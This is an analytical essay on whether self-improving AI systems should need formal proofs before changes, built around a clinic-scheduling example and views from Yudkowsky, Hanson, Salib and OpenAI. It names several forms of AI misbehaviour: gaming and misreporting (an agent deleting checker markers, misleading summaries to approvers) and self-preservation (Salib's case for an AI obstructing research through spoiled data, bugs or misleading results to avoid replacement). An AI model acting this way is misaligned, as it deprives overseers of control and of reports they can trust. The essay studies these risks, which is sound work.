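Small risks add up over many changes, but an error budget can cap the total risk however many changes are made. Errors are roughly independent if they have separate causes, such as slips in unrelated parts of the program that different tests failed to catch, but dependent if they share a cause, such as a flaw in the evaluator, in a language model that writes every change, or in code that each version inherits.

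If errors have a common cause, a clean record is good evidence that the cause is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the clinic's evaluator has a flaw that makes 1% of the admitted changes harmful, and that without the flaw none are. An evaluator with the flaw has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of admitting 300 harmless changes in a row. After such a run, the probability of the flaw is

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

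With one change a night, the clinic could reach this point within a year. But the calculation holds only if someone would have noticed any harm and future changes resemble past ones. A system that gets better at finding high scores will eventually propose changes unlike any the evaluator has judged.

The designer decides whether an altered system judges later changes. The altered system does so in the clinic's program, which replaces its own scoring rule, and can do so in a Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its benchmark outside the agents, but one agent still fooled a checker by deleting the markers the checker relied on. Even a perfectly protected evaluator stays the same while the candidates become more capable. This premise therefore describes a risk that designers can reduce but probably not remove.

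### When the clinic can go back

The clinic can undo a bad change if it still has a clean copy of the old version, the new routine can't block the restoration, the damage is limited to things a copy can restore, and the staff notice in time. Suppose the clinic keeps backups for 14 days and a new routine corrupts one patient record a day. If the staff notice after 30 days, every backup contains errors. Restoring a backup also doesn't retrieve records that the routine has sent to a stranger.

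After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could stop the agents and retrain the models, but it could not undo the intrusion. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI treats the attack as a warning about automated research, although self-improvement played no part in it.

Yudkowsky also expected events to move too fast for correction, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission sets off an average of 1.0006 more without delay, the output can double in a tenth of a second, before anyone can react. An AI that improves its own ability to improve might similarly advance too fast for its developers to react.

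Hanson doubted that rapid self-improvement would happen in one place. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools for building better tools. The team never became radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. If AI improves the same way, a bad change in one system is less likely to be final, because others can notice it and respond.

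Events since then don't clearly favour either of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that he strongly expected the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and called for extreme caution. But this progress still comes from large companies whose staff direct the work, not from one program rewriting itself overnight. Some permanent harm, such as the leak of the patient records, doesn't depend on speed. The premise that some errors can't be undone is therefore sound, but it applies to a fairly small share of changes.

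### Mistakes that a proof would miss

The weakest premise is that a proof would have caught the harmful changes. This depends on where the mistake is:

| Mistake | Thirty trial evenings | Proof gate |
|---|---|---|
| The planning data still include a retired doctor | Reveal it on the first day of real use | Misses it if the axioms include her too |
| The routine splits long visits in two | Count it as an improvement | Misses it, because the utility function rewards it |
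| The routine wipes the patient list on one evening in 100,000 | Almost certainly miss it | Catches it if the required proof covers the list |
| The routine counts bookings instead of kept appointments | Probably miss the later harm | Catches it if the axioms predict the triple bookings |
| The routine loosens the gate for its successors | Miss it unless someone tests the new gate | Catches it if the proof covers later decisions, which the Löbian obstacle makes difficult |

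Proof is most useful against rare failures in software that people can describe exactly. It doesn't help when the description or the aim is wrong. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about aims. In 2008 he imagined an AI that could modify itself with "deterministic precision" and whose programmers had strong insight into intelligence. Such an AI might contain an explicit goal that people could reason about, but a trained neural network does not contain one.

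His alternative, a proof that a change is not catastrophic, is easier in one respect, because the clinic wouldn't have to prove that its timetables get better. But it would need a formal definition of catastrophe, which is easy to write for damage to the patient list but not for serious harm to a patient. So the four premises support requiring proof that a change cannot cause certain kinds of irreversible damage, wherever people can define that damage precisely. They don't justify requiring proof that every change is an improvement.

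### Yudkowsky and MIRI's later view

By 2022, Yudkowsky was asking for much less than proof. He wrote that when he called alignment difficult, he did not mean "provable" alignment. He would accept a powerful AI that did one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought developers were nowhere near even that.

MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it considered very unlikely to succeed in time. It has since argued for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Both he and MIRI concluded that developers should stop because proofs would not be ready, not that tests were good enough.

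Some researchers, such as Demski and colleagues, have continued the mathematical work.

### Neural networks without proofs

The most practical objection is that nobody can meet the requirement. The leading AI systems are neural networks with billions of weights or more, and no one has a formal statement of "answers honestly" to prove about them. Even for a much simpler property of a language model as small as GPT-2, Scrivens had to rely on an estimate. Requiring proof of improvement would block practically every training run, including those that make harmless changes, and so amount to a ban on the most successful method in the field.

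Supporters of requiring proof can reply that being unable to prove anything about a change does not make it safer. If a training run might do permanent, large-scale damage, a rule that prevents the run may be working as intended. This reply is strong for the most dangerous systems but weak for a clinic's system whose worst likely outcome is a bad timetable.

Supporters of requiring proof can also ask for proofs about the software around the network, such as a proof that a filter blocks every attempt to delete a patient record. This works if the system can cause the harm only through a few well-defined actions. It doesn't work if the harm depends on what a text means, for example when a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, because no one can write an exact rule for what the filter should block.

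### If only careful developers comply

Requiring proof could increase the danger if only some developers complied. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be the first to build a powerful self-improving AI. The careful one would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it were first, and the careless one 15%, so the overall risk is 10%. If the careful company drops out because it can't find a proof, the careless one is certain to be first, and the risk rises to 15%.

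This calculation assumes that the careful company has no influence on its rival. If its example, published research or lobbying brought the rival's risk below 10%, dropping out would have been worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that people can tell which company is careful, though every company has a reason to claim to be.

The argument is much stronger against a voluntary requirement than against one that binds everyone. If neither company could proceed without proof, neither would cause this kind of disaster. Whether they could agree depends on what each wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each prefers to cooperate as long as it can trust the other to do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, since a disaster would hit the winner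 too. Even in a stag hunt, the cooperation needed would be difficult.

Some companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt. In June 2026, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could make a coordinated slowdown possible, and that Anthropic thought slowing global AI development would probably be good if it could be done. The trust needed for cooperation is harder to find. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slower pace in September, Chinese state media called it a disguised attempt to hold back China, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026).

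A proof has the advantage that a rival or a regulator can check it without trusting the developer. They would still have to confirm that the developer is running the program the proof covers and isn't training another one elsewhere.

### Reliable machines that nobody proved safe

Engineers have made dangerous machines very reliable without complete proofs. Airlines have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. The industry achieved this by testing parts, introducing designs gradually, having them independently reviewed and investigating accidents. A chain of 100 clinics could similarly try each new routine in one clinic for a month, so that any fault that appeared in that time would affect only that clinic.

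For most changes, this is a better approach than requiring proof. It takes less work, and it can catch the retired doctor and possibly the split visits. But it takes many runs to rule out rare disasters. If the runs are independent, you need about 3/p of them without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, which is about three million runs for a rate of one in a million.

The world's airlines make that many flights in about a month. A clinic that makes one timetable a night would need more than 8,000 years to make that many, and 100 clinics would need 82. Each self-modification may also make earlier runs irrelevant as evidence about the current system. Aircraft designs change slowly, and an aircraft does not redesign itself or its inspectors' tests. Airlines also learned a great deal from crashes, which is possible only if the industry survives each one. The argument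 from ordinary engineering is therefore least convincing for rare, irreversible failures, which are also the failures that best justify requiring proof.

### Proving only the evaluator

A designer could require proof for the evaluator alone and rely on tests for everything else. The clinic's evaluator might be a short program that draws the test lists, tracks the error budget, keeps the old routine and rejects any candidate that fails. The clinic would prove once that this program works as described and that no candidate can write to it. After that, the clinic could change the planning routine every night without another proof.

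This would largely deal with the danger that an altered system judges later changes, and it would secure a condition that statistical certificates rely on. It seems the most practical way to use proof in a self-improving system. The proof would have to cover the records that the evaluator reads, or a routine could falsify them. The proof would not show that the test measures the right thing, and the system could never improve its own evaluator. People would have to replace the test if the clinic outgrew it.

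### Asking a person each time

People can also catch mistakes that escape both proofs and tests. A receptionist who looked at a timetable full of split visits would probably see that something was wrong. But human approval works only if the approver has the time and knowledge to understand the change.

Human review of AI agents' work is already demanding at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Even if the staff did nothing but check this work, each person would have to review about three agent-workdays of it every day. More than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed human intervention, so people currently do much more than approve finished work. As agents need less help, their supervisors will probably understand less of what they approve.

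An AI can also mislead the approver. Demski and colleagues warn that an AI could remove its safeguards by manipulating people instead of changing its own code. An obvious way to manipulate them would be to write a misleading summary of its own change.

The clinic's staff could focus on the changes that matter most, such as those to the scoring rule, the gate or anything that can write to the patient list. Similarly, OpenAI's proposals for international standards include rules for human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom.

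### OpenAI's position on autonomous self-improvement

In September 2026, OpenAI said that nobody should yet pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, defines as AI systems independently driving successive generations of increasingly capable AI. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on 9 September that this was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI repeated this on 21 September, adding that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

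Like Yudkowsky, OpenAI rejects starting first and correcting mistakes later. But it does not ask for proof, and Lehane does not say what evidence would show that the process was safe. He wants governments to set shared safety thresholds for slowing or stopping development. OpenAI's own safeguards include a test gate, a mandatory alignment evaluation before it uses a model more widely inside the company.

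The position also permits a lot of automation short of full autonomy. According to Fortune, OpenAI is still working towards an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and need less supervision. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among its goals, but that wording would technically cover a person who approves each new model without understanding it.

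It is also unclear who would decide that the time had come. Until binding rules exist, developers judge the safety of their own systems. Lehane supports mandatory national safety rules in the United States, with common testing and independent assessment. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's proposed international standards would not automatically require a licence or a review before release.

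In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from ai-today.org.

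### An AI with reason not to improve itself

An AI might choose not to improve itself even if no rule required it to hold back. Salib, a law professor, argues that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten its predecessor in the same way that such an AI would threaten people. An AI that understood this and could not verify or control its successor's goals would have reason to wait.

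Copying the training objective into the successor would not solve the problem. Suppose a system trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. It trains a successor with the same objective, and the successor learns to value casting, which is more efficient. The successor does better on the training objective but fails by the first system's learned goal. Salib cites an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests but learned to collect keys. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected keys it had no use for.

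What an AI does would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities, namely recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognise, improve, align | It waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | It waits until it can do both |
| Improve, recognise, align | It improves at first, then pauses |
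| Improve, align, recognise, or any order that starts with align | It improves without a pause |

Salib considers the first order by far the most likely. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to understand only that it has goals and that a successor might have different ones. Self-improvement also requires expertise in machine learning, and alignment seems harder still. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, if AI systems can influence it.

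The argument fails when building an unproven successor has a higher expected value than waiting. Suppose the clinic's program earns 20 points a day by its own goal, and a successor would earn 30 if it had the same goal and 0 if it did not. If p is the probability that the goal differs, the successor's expected score is 30(1 − p), so the program should build it whenever p is below one third. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the staff will replace the program with an unrelated one if it does nothing. Waiting is then worth only 10 points, and the program should build the successor whenever p is below two thirds. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models and treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for the AI to build a successor without proof.

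The argument also doesn't apply to systems that improve without any model of their own goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs only a coding agent, a benchmark and an archive. Salib excludes such tools from his definition of self-improvement, though he calls their use by people a serious danger. Other changes, such as moving the same program to faster hardware, may carry little risk for the AI. If developers decide to retrain a model, its preferences may make no difference.

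Competition between AI systems could also push them to improve, but Salib thinks they might cooperate better than people do, because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code. He also suggests that they could stop people from building more capable AI by spoiling data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. That might slow progress, but a developer would have to treat such a system as dangerous too, since it could use the same methods to corrupt the evaluator.
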